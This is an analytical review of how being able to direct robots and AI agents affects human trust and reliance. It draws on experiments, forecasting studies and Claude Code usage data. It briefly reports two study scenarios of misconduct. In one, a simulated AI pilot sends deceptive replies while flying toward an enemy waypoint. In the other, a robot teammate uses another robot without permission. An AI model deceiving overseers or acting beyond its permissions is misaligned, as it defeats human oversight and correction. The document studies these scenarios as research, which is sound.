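Direction also takes time. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that plan mode adds overhead, and advises them to skip it when they could describe the change in one sentence. An agent that needs approval may sit idle until the user returns. Corrections can also slow the agent. In Zou and colleagues' test, added requirements barely changed the number of actions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 more tokens (fragments of text) per task, while Opus produced only 138 more.

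Another drawback is that a directable machine can carry out a person's mistakes. The warehouse robot blocked the exit by following its directions exactly. Being able to withdraw an order helps only if the machine has not already done something irreversible.

These demands grow when one person directs many agents. If each agent needs a decision every 20 minutes, and each decision takes two minutes, including the time to remember what the agent is doing, ten agents will occupy the person completely. Mozannar and colleagues consider people's capacity to oversee agents the main limit on running many at once. One of their participants found it hard to return to a task after missing what had happened. In 2001, Myers and Morley similarly judged disaster relief operations too large and complex for a human commander to manage directly.

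In coactive design, a machine needs sufficient direction, which is usually much less than constant direction. Mozannar and colleagues offer some evidence that a little direction can help a lot. They gave Magentic-UI 162 research questions and replaced the human user with a language model that had extra information about each one. The system's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, though it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the simulated user also commented on plans, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, so the gain did not come only from the requests for help. Real users would also be slower and less patient.

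How much directability an agent needs depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes Alicia, a personal agent that can draft emails freely but needs confirmation to send them. Ouilhet Olmos, who built and uses Alicia, would also apply directability to what an agent remembers and learns, because a false idea in its memory can affect many later tasks. Ordinary users do not yet have most of the controls this would require.

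An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions saves the user a good deal of attention, but some mistakes get through. The agent that compared routes to the university left the wrong address in the "From" box and reported the result. Neither action was irreversible, so an approval rule based on irreversibility would not have stopped it. The user would have had to check the box and correct the address before relying on the answer.

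## Why the ability to direct a teammate should raise trust

A user who can find the wrong address on the map and correct it risks less by having the agent plan another route. That is a good reason to use the agent again, but less clearly a reason to trust it, because the agent is just as likely as before to leave the wrong address in the box.

### Deciding to take a risk on a partner

In 2021, Johnson and Bradshaw proposed a model of how someone decides whether to take a risk on a partner. The person has a view of how trustworthy the partner is, which may be mistaken. They weigh the possible losses against the possible gains, given the task and circumstances. They also consider alternatives, such as doing the job themselves, and may simply prefer one. The outcome changes their view of the partner and affects the next decision.

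An operator who thinks a robot usually grasps well might still take over in the last minute of a run, because a dropped hose would leave no time for another try. Their view of the robot hasn't changed, but the risk is higher. The same operator might leave balance to a robot that often falls, because balancing it by hand over a slow connection would be worse. Neither choice shows how much the operator trusts the robot.

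Mayer and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler rule: people go ahead if their trust in a party is greater than the risk they see in the situation. For example, a supervisor who trusts an employee takes a risk only when they let the employee handle an important account, because the supervisor may suffer the consequences if the employee mishandles it. Mayer and colleagues also allow for a person's general readiness to trust, which matters before the person knows anything about the other party. Two operators who have never used a robot may therefore trust it to different degrees at first.

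Directability can affect this decision by reducing the possible loss, by adding an option between keeping the whole job and handing it all over, and by giving the person evidence about the machine. Only the evidence directly affects how trustworthy the machine seems. The other two effects make relying on the machine more attractive even if the person's opinion of it stays the same.

### What a driving instructor's controls change

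Suppose the same learner drives three cars. The instructor has a full set of duplicate controls in the first, only a brake in the second, and no controls in the third.

With full controls, the instructor might take the learner onto a busy road quite early, because they can steer, brake or accelerate out of most mistakes. With only a brake, they would probably choose quieter streets, because the brake helps if the learner misses a red light but not if the car stalls on a railway crossing. With no controls, the instructor can only speak and might stay in an empty car park, even though the learner drives equally well in all three cars.

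The most obvious effect of a driving instructor's controls, such as the duplicate brake, is to limit the damage from a learner's error. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, distinguish this kind of control, which prevents harm after a mistake, from control that prevents the mistake. A reminder to slow down before a bend may prevent a mistake, so it can make the learner more reliable, at least while the instructor is there to give it.

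Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control can lower trust as well as raise it, because it can make a partner less reliable. An instructor who talks constantly may fluster the learner. Control can also make a machine less reliable, as when the disaster-relief supervisor's policies left an agent with no permitted response to a medical emergency.

Being able to direct a teammate also makes partial trust practical. A driving instructor with duplicate pedals can control the speed while the learner steers, then hand over the pedals as the learner improves. An operator might let a robot reach for a hose but require a check of its grip before it lifts. If the operator had to hand over all of the grasp or none, they might never let the robot try. Partial trust can lead to fuller trust, though it may also be the right place to stop if the robot never becomes good at judging its own grip.

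Finally, a person can use direction to test whether a partner complies. The instructor can ask the learner to pull over on a quiet street before the learner has to do it in traffic, and the operator can pause the robot during a harmless movement. People judge an agent partly by how quickly and reliably they can correct it when something goes wrong, so a successful test gives them a reason to think better of the machine itself.

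Such a test has to check what the machine does as well as what it reports. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues simulated a hijacking in which a remotely piloted aircraft headed for an enemy waypoint while its AI pilot, played by an experimenter, sent deceptive replies. A teammate who relied only on the replies could have concluded that the pilot was complying.

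A robot that follows instructions also isn't necessarily competent. The warehouse robot that blocked the emergency exit would have passed any test of obedience. And test results from easy conditions may not hold in harder ones, since a robot that stops promptly at walking pace may take much longer to stop at full speed.

### A threshold for relying on a machine

The following calculation is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers, of how direction can change the decision to rely on a machine. It uses six quantities:

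- *p* is the probability that the machine succeeds
- *G* is the gain from a success
- *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody catches
- *c* is the share of failures that direction catches, which then cost nothing
- *k* is the cost of directing the machine, in time and attention
- *A* is the value of doing the job oneself

Relying on the machine is better on average when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L* − *k* > *A*

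The first term is the expected gain and the second is the expected loss from failures that slip through. Rearranging gives the lowest probability of success at which relying on the machine is worthwhile:

*p* > (*A* + *k* + (1 − *c*)*L*) / (*G* + (1 − *c*)*L*)

Suppose a success is worth 10, an uncaught failure loses 60, and doing the job oneself is worth 2. Without direction, both *c* and *k* are zero, and the threshold is 62/70, or about 0.89. If direction catches three quarters of the failures and lowers the payoff by 1, the threshold falls to 18/25, or 0.72.

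Suppose a machine succeeds 80% of the time. Without direction, relying on it yields an average of 8 − 12 = −4, so the person should do the job. With direction, it yields 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, which is better than the 2 from doing the job themselves, so the person should use the machine. Someone who counted only how often people used the machine would see a large increase, even though neither its reliability nor anyone's opinion of it had changed.

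Direction does not always lower the threshold, as the other rows of this table show.

| Situation | Loss from an uncaught failure | Share caught | Cost of directing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, no direction | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| High stakes, cheap direction | 60 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.72 |
| High stakes, expensive direction | 60 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Low stakes, no direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
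| Low stakes, cheap direction | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.32 |

If directing the machine takes too much attention, or if its mistakes hardly matter, the person does better to let it work alone. Direction also has to catch enough failures to justify the effort. In the high-stakes case with a cost of 1, direction lowers the threshold only if it catches more than about 15% of failures.

The formula probably understates the value of direction in some jobs, because it assigns no value to a caught failure. The Florida team's operator often corrected a bad step and then finished the grasp. If every caught failure still ended in success, the threshold when direction takes little effort would fall from 0.72 to 0.60.

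It also gives doing the job oneself a fixed value, which is too simple. In *Committing to interdependence*, Razin and Feigh (2021) consider a person choosing between a car's autonomous mode and driving manually. They value a successful autonomous trip at 50 and a failed one at −100. Driving manually is worth −50 if the driver has an accident and believes the car would have managed, because the driver regrets the choice. It is worth 30 if the driver then learns that the autonomous mode doesn't work, because the driver feels vindicated. With those numbers, the autonomous mode is better on average if it works more than about 57% of the time. Without the regret, the threshold would be higher.

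A more basic objection is that a single probability leaves out why a person expects success. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) criticise purely quantitative accounts of trust from economics and game theory, and describe it as a structure of beliefs and goals. Two robots might each succeed 80% of the time but fail for different reasons. One cannot see dark objects, and the other ignores instructions when it is busy. An operator could easily help the first by pointing out the dark objects, but would have trouble helping the second. The formula can represent this difference through *c*, but only after the operator has worked out why each robot fails.

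### Whether control replaces trust

The calculation shows why direction might increase reliance, but the claim that it increases trust must still answer an objection. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, trust must not depend on being able to control the other party. Suppose an instructor would let a learner onto a busy road only in a car with duplicate controls. The instructor relies on the learner more, but because this willingness depends on the controls, the instructor may trust the learner no more than before.

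Razin and Feigh report that later definitions of trust in robots have often dropped the clause about control, though some researchers have since tried to specify what such control involves. Bhatti and colleagues quote the full definition but consider it incomplete. For their own study, they define trust in a teammate as the expectation that teammates will share the information they anticipate each other needing. Whether a definition includes the clause about control affects how to read a result. Under the shortened definition, a researcher might say that a person who uses a robot with a stop button within reach trusts it. Under the full definition, the researcher would also need to know whether the person would use the robot without the button.

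The disagreement over whether control replaces trust or strengthens it predates robots. According to Razin and Feigh, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that systems of control replace trust in a complex world. Castelfranchi and Falcone later argued that control conflicts only with a narrow kind of trust, and can strengthen a broader kind that includes confidence in laws, contracts and social norms. On that view, a passenger may trust a driverless car partly because of the engineers who designed it and the laws that regulate it.

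Direction can likewise produce trust in an arrangement. The instructor may be confident in the combination of the learner, the duplicate brake and their own reactions, but have little confidence in the learner alone. The instructor's confidence in the combination is useful to know about when the brake is always there, but it is dangerous to remove the brake and assume that this confidence still applies.

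Research on people at work suggests that control can reduce trust. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) note that some forms of control may signal bad intentions and weaken people's own motivation to cooperate. Mayer and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that employees may take frequent surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate. Much of this doesn't apply to directing machines, because a grasping routine, for example, has no motivation to weaken. It could still matter in coactive design, where people and machines direct each other, because a person may resent a machine that keeps checking or correcting their work.

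Mayer and colleagues also warn that a strong system of control can prevent trust from developing, because people attribute good behaviour to the control rather than to trustworthiness. This problem does apply to machines. If an operator corrects every grasp, the operator learns little about what the robot could do alone, even after a long run of successes.

The best reply to the objection is that being able to direct a machine can lead people to use it when they otherwise wouldn't, and trust can grow from that experience. In the high-stakes example, say the person thinks the machine succeeds 80% of the time when the true figure is 95%. Without direction, they would need to believe it succeeds more than 89% of the time before using it, so they do the job themselves and may never discover their mistake. Direction lowers that threshold to 72%, so they use the machine and see how it does. If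 they come to believe that it succeeds more than 89% of the time, they will be willing to use it without the controls. That willingness meets the 1995 definition of trust, even though the controls helped to produce it.

This works only if the experience is informative. If each attempt is independent, a machine that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of 20 successes in a row, while one that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 1% chance. Twenty straight successes are therefore good evidence that the machine is better than 80% if nobody intervened, but much weaker evidence if they included a dozen corrections. In the Florida team's hose runs, the scripts that ran without intervention best show what the scripts could do by themselves.

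This gives the person directing a machine a reason to hold back when doing so is safe. Experience can also lower trust, and should if the machine is worse than expected. Directing the machine then helps the person calibrate their trust.

In practice, control also tends to leave a person somewhat vulnerable, so they still need some trust. In the high-stakes example, a failure without direction leaves the person 62 worse off than if they had done the job themselves. With direction, the average failure leaves them 18 worse off, a much smaller loss but one they still have to accept. Razin and Feigh explain that game theorists count a choice as one of trust only if it involves this kind of exposure to loss.

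Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that complete control is unattainable in open-ended environments. They think trust there also depends on responsivity, a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. Their working criteria include whether the machine detects when a person has missed a signal, gives timely warning when it lacks what it needs for a task, and puts the team's shared goals ahead of one person's local goals.

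Direction might also affect trust through responsivity, when a machine accepts a correction and then applies the reason for it elsewhere. If a user corrects one starting point and the agent then checks the other addresses in the task, the user learns that the agent understood the problem, which a stop button cannot show. Chiou and Lee have not yet tested this idea with a finished measure. They describe preliminary criteria and a review that found substantial support for them in earlier research, with a study of human participants still to come.

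### When the feeling of control misleads

People act on the control they think they have. If they overestimate it, being able to direct a machine can lead them to rely on it when they should not.

Suppose the person with the 80% machine believes they will catch three quarters of its failures but actually catches only one quarter. They expect an average result of 4, which is better than the 2 they would get by doing the job themselves, but the real average is 8 − 9 − 1 = −2. They would have been right to refuse the machine if it had no controls, but they made a worse decision because they overestimated how well they could use the controls.

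An unreliable stop button, a busy operator or a late warning can each make *c* smaller than it seems. Some mistakes are also harder to catch than others. A person who corrects a robot's small errors all day may conclude that they have it under control, even though they have never had to deal with the rare error that would cause real damage.

An instructor can reduce this danger by practising with the duplicate brake at realistic speeds. Designers can likewise rehearse interventions under the workload and delays that operators will face, and record how many failures the operators catch. These rehearsals test the person, the interface and the machine together, and *c* depends on all three. The results may still be too optimistic, because people watch more closely when they expect a failure.

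A related danger is that operators credit the robot for successes that depended on their own interventions. After months of successful supervised work, they may forget how often they stepped in and conclude that the robot is ready to work alone. A log that separates successes with help from successes without it would give them better evidence than memory.

### Adding trust to the interdependence analysis

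In 2021, Johnson and Bradshaw also added a trust column to the interdependence analysis table. In the original table, the analyst rates what the performer can do. In the new column, the analyst considers whether others would trust the performer to do it, which may not match the performer's ability.

Johnson and Bradshaw's example is aircraft collision avoidance. The job includes detecting another aircraft, judging whether the two are likely to collide, choosing a manoeuvre and flying it. If software can do all of this, an analyst using the original table could colour its cells green. Even then, a pilot might trust the software to detect traffic but not to take the controls, because a sudden, unnecessary manoeuvre could injure passengers or bring the aircraft close to a third one.

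The column matters because low trust can create a need for teamwork even where the machine can already work alone. From the green cells, a designer might conclude that the software needs no help. If the designer also knows that pilots don't trust it with the controls, the software could show them the threat and the planned manoeuvre, and let them change or cancel it. The designer could also give the software only the part of the job that pilots trust it to do. On most airliners today, for example, the collision-avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre.

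Giving people more ways to direct a system is not always the right response to low trust. When two aircraft are on a collision course, there may be only seconds to act, and a system that waits for approval could respond too late. If the system is reliable, designers may do better to give pilots experience with it in a simulator. Designers should therefore compare the trust rating in the column with the system's record before they build a new control.

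Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, thought that a single trust column was too coarse. They pointed out that it covers trust only in the performer, and proposed dividing trust into parts that are easier to assess and update. In their Interdependence and Trust Analysis framework, the analyst answers three questions about each task:

- Can they do it, in the sense of having the skill and knowledge?
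- Will they do it, given their intentions and preferences?
- Do external factors, such as permissions and resources, allow it?

The analyst answers these questions with a tick or a cross for the person alone, the machine alone and the two working jointly. One cross rules an option out. The table then shows which of five arrangements are possible: the person alone, the person with the machine's support, the machine alone, the machine with the person's support, or both together because neither can do without the other. The designer chooses among those that remain.

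Centeio Jorge and colleagues demonstrate this with a person and a kitchen robot making fries. Either of them can wash the potatoes, so all five arrangements are feasible. The person will peel potatoes only with company. The robot may not hold a knife, so the person has to chop without help. The person does not know how to fry and is afraid of burns, so the robot has to do the frying.

Asking about willingness reveals problems that the original table could miss. For example, someone may be willing to carry a light object alone but not with a robot, yet welcome the robot's help with a heavy one. A designer who considered only strength might add a robot that annoyed the person and slowed the work. Willingness is a stranger idea when applied to a machine, but it has a clear meaning for agents that can decline a task because their current one has a higher priority.

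The ticks and crosses also lose information. In the original table, yellow could mark a robot that usually succeeds, but here the analyst has to decide whether "usually" counts as yes. Partial trust is hard to record for the same reason. A robot that is safe only under supervision might get a cross for working alone and a tick for working jointly, but neither mark shows how much supervision it needs. The fries example also treats all joint chopping as impossible because the robot is not allowed to hold a knife, although it could perhaps pass the potatoes.

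Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated the framework with nine people. They first interviewed two pairs of researchers, who found an early version of the table overwhelming to fill in. Centeio Jorge and colleagues then simplified the table and gave it to a group of two firefighters and three researchers, who had 20 minutes to apply it to a robot searching a burning building. The firefighters' department already had a remotely controlled robot, and for the exercise the group imagined that it could move by itself.

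The researchers concluded that the table could help with making decisions and help teammates compare their beliefs, but that this benefit has to be weighed against the effort of filling it in. They did not test whether teams designed with it performed better or had better-calibrated trust.

The framework leaves the final choice to the designer because, as Centeio Jorge and colleagues note, that choice depends mainly on the risk the designer sees. The framework has no separate place to record whether a person could interrupt or correct the machine once work has begun. It includes permissions under external factors, but these set limits in advance. For a robot that may enter a burning building, the designer would still have to ask whether the firefighter outside can make it turn back.

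## Studies that measured direction and trust

Few researchers have tested whether people trust a machine more when they can direct it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 empirical studies of people working with agents and found the field fragmented, with many research questions based on intuition rather than a shared framework. The experiment closest to the question of direction and trust is a 2021 bachelor's project at Delft University of Technology with 12 participants.

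### A game with a tiger in it

In *Directability's influence on human-agent trust*, Jiang, Verhagen and colleagues used Blocks World for Teams, the block-collecting game in which Johnson and colleagues studied opaque agents in 2012. Jiang's team added a fire and a tiger. The fire ended the game if it burned the player or the agent. The tiger bit the player at their first encounter and ended the game by eating them at the second. It couldn't hurt the agent, so sending the agent was the sensible way to get a block out of the tiger's room.

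Players directed the agent by typing short codes: "c3" ordered it to go to room 3, "s3" suggested that it go there, and "w3" warned it to stay away. The agent always obeyed commands, sometimes followed suggestions, with a probability the players didn't know, and rarely ignored warnings. With no command or suggestion to follow, it picked a room at random. It read its messages only when choosing its next room, so players could not redirect it on the way.

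The 12 volunteers practised for two or three rounds and then played four that counted. In one round they could send no messages, and in the other three they could send only commands, only suggestions or only warnings. In a pilot with three people, everyone had played the rounds in the same order, and suggestions, which came last, had scored highest for trust. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this was because the players had become used to the game, so they varied the order in the main experiment. After each round, players answered eight questions on topics including the agent's reliability, predictability and efficiency.

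| Messages the player could send | Average trust (1 to 5) | Standard deviation | Average visits to the tiger's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| Commands | 3.10 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Suggestions | 2.94 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Warnings | 2.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Trust differed significantly across the rounds (p = 0.002). In pairwise comparisons, it was significantly higher with commands or suggestions than with no messages, but no other difference was significant. Jiang and colleagues had expected more binding messages to produce more trust. Commands scored highest, but their lead over suggestions could easily be due to chance.

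A rise of more than one point on a five-point scale is large, but the midpoint is 3, so even with commands the players were only about neutral towards the agent.

The p-value appears to come from the wrong test. Recalculating it from the averages and standard deviations gives the same figure only if the calculation treats the 48 questionnaires as coming from 48 different people, but 12 people filled in four each. This mistake probably did not create the result, because comparing each player's own rounds usually makes a real difference easier to detect.

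The reason trust rose is less clear. Without messages, the agent searched at random, moved at a tenth of the player's speed and could detect blocks only one cell away. The player could see five cells and could command the agent to go straight to a room with the right block. Direction therefore made the agent more efficient and more predictable, and the questionnaire covered both qualities. Players may have trusted the agent more because it had become a better partner. That is still an effect of directability, but it is different from trusting an equally good partner more because one can intervene.

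Winning may also have affected the ratings. Trust averaged 1.09 points higher in rounds that players won than in rounds they lost, nearly as large as the 1.15-point gap between commands and no messages. If messages helped players win, some of the extra trust may have come from winning. But players who trusted the agent may also have used it better and so won more often. Jiang and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

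Jiang and colleagues intended the visits to the tiger's room as a more objective measure of trust. They assumed that players who went in themselves did not trust the agent enough to send it. The counts were small, ranging from 16 visits in total without messages to eight with suggestions, and the differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

But players without messages could not send the agent anywhere, and players with only warnings could only keep it out of a room. In both kinds of round, players who needed a block from the tiger's room had to fetch it themselves or wait for the agent to happen to enter. These were also the rounds in which players visited the tiger most often. The number of visits therefore depended on whether players could send the agent as well as on trust, and that difference alone could explain the pattern.

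The number of visits and the questionnaire ratings were also inconsistent. If both measured trust, players who gave higher ratings should have made fewer visits. With commands, the correlation was −0.56, which is consistent with this but just short of statistical significance with 12 players. The correlation was −0.06 with warnings, 0.04 with suggestions and 0.35 without messages. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and do not combine the two measures.

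Some participants in China played through a server in Delft and waited about three seconds for a response to each key press. If the delay affected all four of a player's rounds, it probably obscured the differences more than it caused them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that directability improves trust, but warn that the sample is too small for the conclusion to be fully reliable.

### When the agent gives the orders

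In coactive design, machines may also direct people. Another Delft experiment tested this with 40 participants aged 18 to 24, most of them from Europe and all with advanced knowledge of computer science. Each played a search-and-rescue game with an agent called RescueBot and had ten minutes to bring eight victims to safety. RescueBot gave tips to half the players and orders to the other half. Players could ignore the tips or orders they received.

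The researchers measured the human's trustworthiness rather than trust in the agent. They used the game's records to score each player's ability, benevolence and integrity. Integrity depended partly on whether players searched the rooms they had said they would. Overall trustworthiness averaged 0.701 for players who received orders and 0.675 for those who received tips, but the difference was not significant (p = .085). The players' ratings of their own trustworthiness did not differ significantly either (0.81 against 0.742, p = .153), although those who received orders rated their ability and integrity higher.

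The researchers also reported a significant rise in benevolence in the game's records (p = .011), but their figures do not support it. The averages were 0.581 and 0.566. With the reported standard deviations and 20 players in each group, that difference gives a p-value of about 0.8. The same calculation for overall trustworthiness gives about 0.5 rather than .085, so the evidence for any effect is even weaker than it first appears.

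The benevolence score also depended partly on how often and how quickly players did what RescueBot told them, so even a real increase might have reflected obedience more than goodwill. Because the researchers did not ask whether players trusted RescueBot, the experiment cannot show whether taking orders from a machine makes people trust it more or less.

### More control without more trust

If being able to direct an agent builds trust, giving a person more authority over it might help repair trust after the agent oversteps. Kroon (2025) tested this idea with 30 people in *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft.

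Each participant led a search-and-rescue team with two robots. HelperBot followed instructions, while RescueBot explored by itself and had to ask the participant before using HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot called HelperBot away without permission.

RescueBot then promised all the participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also gave up some authority. It began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let the participant forbid it to call on HelperBot at all. Kroon measured trust before the breach, just after it and at the end of the mission.

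| Repair | Trust before the breach | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and less authority for RescueBot | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Neither repair restored trust. After the breach, average trust fell by another 1.4 points in the promise-only group and by 6.6 points in the group that gained control. Kroon also gives the second figure as 5.9. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = .147).

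This does not show that control reduced trust. RescueBot treated both groups identically until the breach was over, but by then trust had fallen by 6.2 points in one group and 2.1 in the other. If chance could produce a gap of about four points before the button appeared, it could also produce the later gap of about five. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need 80 to 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

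Some participants may also not have seen the breach as a breach. One wrote that the robots had acted "100% on my decisions". The simulation also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second by the end of the mission, which may have reduced trust.

Six of the 15 people with the button never pressed it. Of the nine who forbade RescueBot to use HelperBot, five had lifted the ban by the end. A drawback of the ban was that participants might have to help RescueBot with heavy jobs themselves. Kroon also suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of the breach. One participant with the button thought full control was unnecessary as long as the robots kept reporting what they were doing, which suggests that observability mattered more to them than extra authority.

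*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) also found no significant effect of control on trust, in a much larger experiment with agents built on a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The analysis covered 248 people recruited online. Each worked with an agent on six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

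In a study by He et al., an agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The study varied participants' involvement in each stage, which produced four groups. During planning, some participants could add, delete, edit or split steps, while others had to accept the plan as written. During execution, some could approve each action, comment on it or replace it with their own, while others had to accept whatever the agent did.

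| Who controlled the plan | Who controlled the execution | Tasks with a correct result | Calibrated trust in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Agent alone | 54% | 51% |
| Agent alone | Agent, with the user stepping in | 53% | 50% |
| Agent, with user edits | Agent alone | 47% | 50% |
| Agent, with user edits | Agent, with the user stepping in | 56% | 50% |

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could step in during execution changed at least one action. But involvement in either planning or execution made no significant difference to participants' ratings of the agent's reliability, its predictability, its developers' intentions or their general trust in it.

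He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted a worse one. Calibrated answers averaged about 50%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. For the alarm, flight and travel plans, which were correct, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated, depending on the task and group. For the other three plans, which were flawed, the rate was 3% to 27%. Most people trusted the plan whether it was good or bad, and being able to edit it did not help them tell the difference.

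Control had mixed effects on performance. In the currency task, the agent had put two transactions into one step but could carry out only one action per step. It always failed when it followed its own plan, while groups that could split the step succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. Stepping in during execution raised success on the trip to Japan from about 5% to about 22%. But when people could edit the alarm plan, which was already correct, success fell from around 92% to 79%.

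People who were more involved also reported a heavier mental load. Those who could edit plans were less confident about the planning stage, and those who could step in during execution were less confident about that stage. Control may have made people notice more ways for the agent to fail, or it may have made the job harder, but He and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but not necessarily a small one. The agent was much weaker than current agents, and even with the most control, people got correct results in little more than half the tasks. In Jiang's game, by contrast, a command reliably sent the agent where the player wanted. Jiang's players could also compare rounds with and without control, while each of He's participants saw only one version and so may not have missed the controls they lacked. Either difference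 could help explain why only Jiang found an effect on trust.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

Research on forecasting provides better evidence that a little control changes what people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in *Management Science* in 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for ways to reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than people do.

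In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues told them about a statistical model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose between using their own forecasts and the model's.

Only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. People who could adjust its forecasts also made more accurate forecasts on average, because more of them used the model.

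The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control was necessary. Of the people who could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model. That rose to 71% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% among those limited to 5 and 68% among those limited to 2. People who chose the model did not use all the control they had. Those limited to 2 percentiles, for example, changed the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

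This result is hard to explain by lower risk alone. Even someone who adjusted every forecast in the right direction by the full 2 percentiles could reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. This weak control raised the share of people who chose to use the model by 21 percentage points, although by the earlier threshold calculation it should have little effect on that choice. People may have overestimated what their adjustments could achieve, or they may have valued having some control for its own sake.

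Control led participants to rely more on the model, but this does not mean they trusted it more. In the first two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in the model and how accurate they thought it was, and found no interesting differences between the groups.

The third experiment came closer to showing a change in trust. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, participants learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

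Every group had used the model, so experience with it cannot alone explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues had suggested that people's satisfaction with the process might improve their opinion of the model. If so, control can improve people's opinion of a machine without giving them new evidence of its ability, which is a poor basis for calibrated trust.

The same team replicated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also found again that the amount of control hardly mattered, this time by limiting how many forecasts people could change. In another experiment, people preferred to use forecasts from an earlier, non-expert participant when they could adjust them, so the desire for some control is not specific to machines. But changing a number before submitting it is a narrow form of direction, and the results may not extend to a robot that is already moving.

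### What users of a deployed agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes usage figures for the company's programming agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving every action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

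The Decoder, a technology news site, instead emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still didn't interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns.

Part of the increase in interruptions may come from how Anthropic counts corrections. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one. Once the user lets the agent act without approval, they have to interrupt it to make the same correction. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people directed the agent no more than before.

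An interruption is also not a clear sign of distrust. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Users in this last group may trust the agent as much as before.

Letting the agent run freely does not always show trust either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who face many approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Some may turn the requests off because they are tired of them. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so part of the trend may also come from people learning to change that setting.

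The experienced users were also self-selected. Someone who distrusted the agent after 20 sessions could have stopped using it, and so would not be among the users with 750 sessions. Those who stayed may have been more willing to let it run from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may need to direct an agent less as it improves, so a fall in interventions does not necessarily mean they have become careless.

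These figures are consistent with people giving an agent more freedom when they know they can interrupt it. But every user could interrupt the agent, so the figures cannot show that this ability was the reason. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. Users in law or medicine, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it, might be slower to let an agent work alone.

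### Separating trust from the effects of control

Giving only one group a stop button changes what people in that group can do as well as what they think of the machine, so comparing the two groups' behaviour while only one has the button can't isolate trust. One solution is to remove the button afterwards and ask people in both groups whether they would give the machine another task. Both groups would then face the same choice without the button.

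Dietvorst's third experiment came close to this, because people who had used different methods in the first round chose among similar options in the second. But one option was a model they could adjust, so people who chose an algorithm did not necessarily trust it without being able to adjust it.

Directing a machine can also change how well it works, which could itself affect trust. An experimenter could account for this with a yoked design, recording one person's session and replaying the machine's movements to a second person who has no control over it. In Jiang's game, the second player would see the agent go to the same rooms in the same order but could not send it there. If the first player still trusted the agent more, better performance could not explain the difference. The second player's own movements would complicate the comparison, since the agent might arrive for a block that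 player had already taken.

The questions can also be ambiguous. Someone who agrees that "the robot is reliable" may mean that it works well alone, or that it works well because they can correct it. Researchers could ask about each separately. They could also ask before people learn the outcome, so that a win or a lucky result does not influence the answers.

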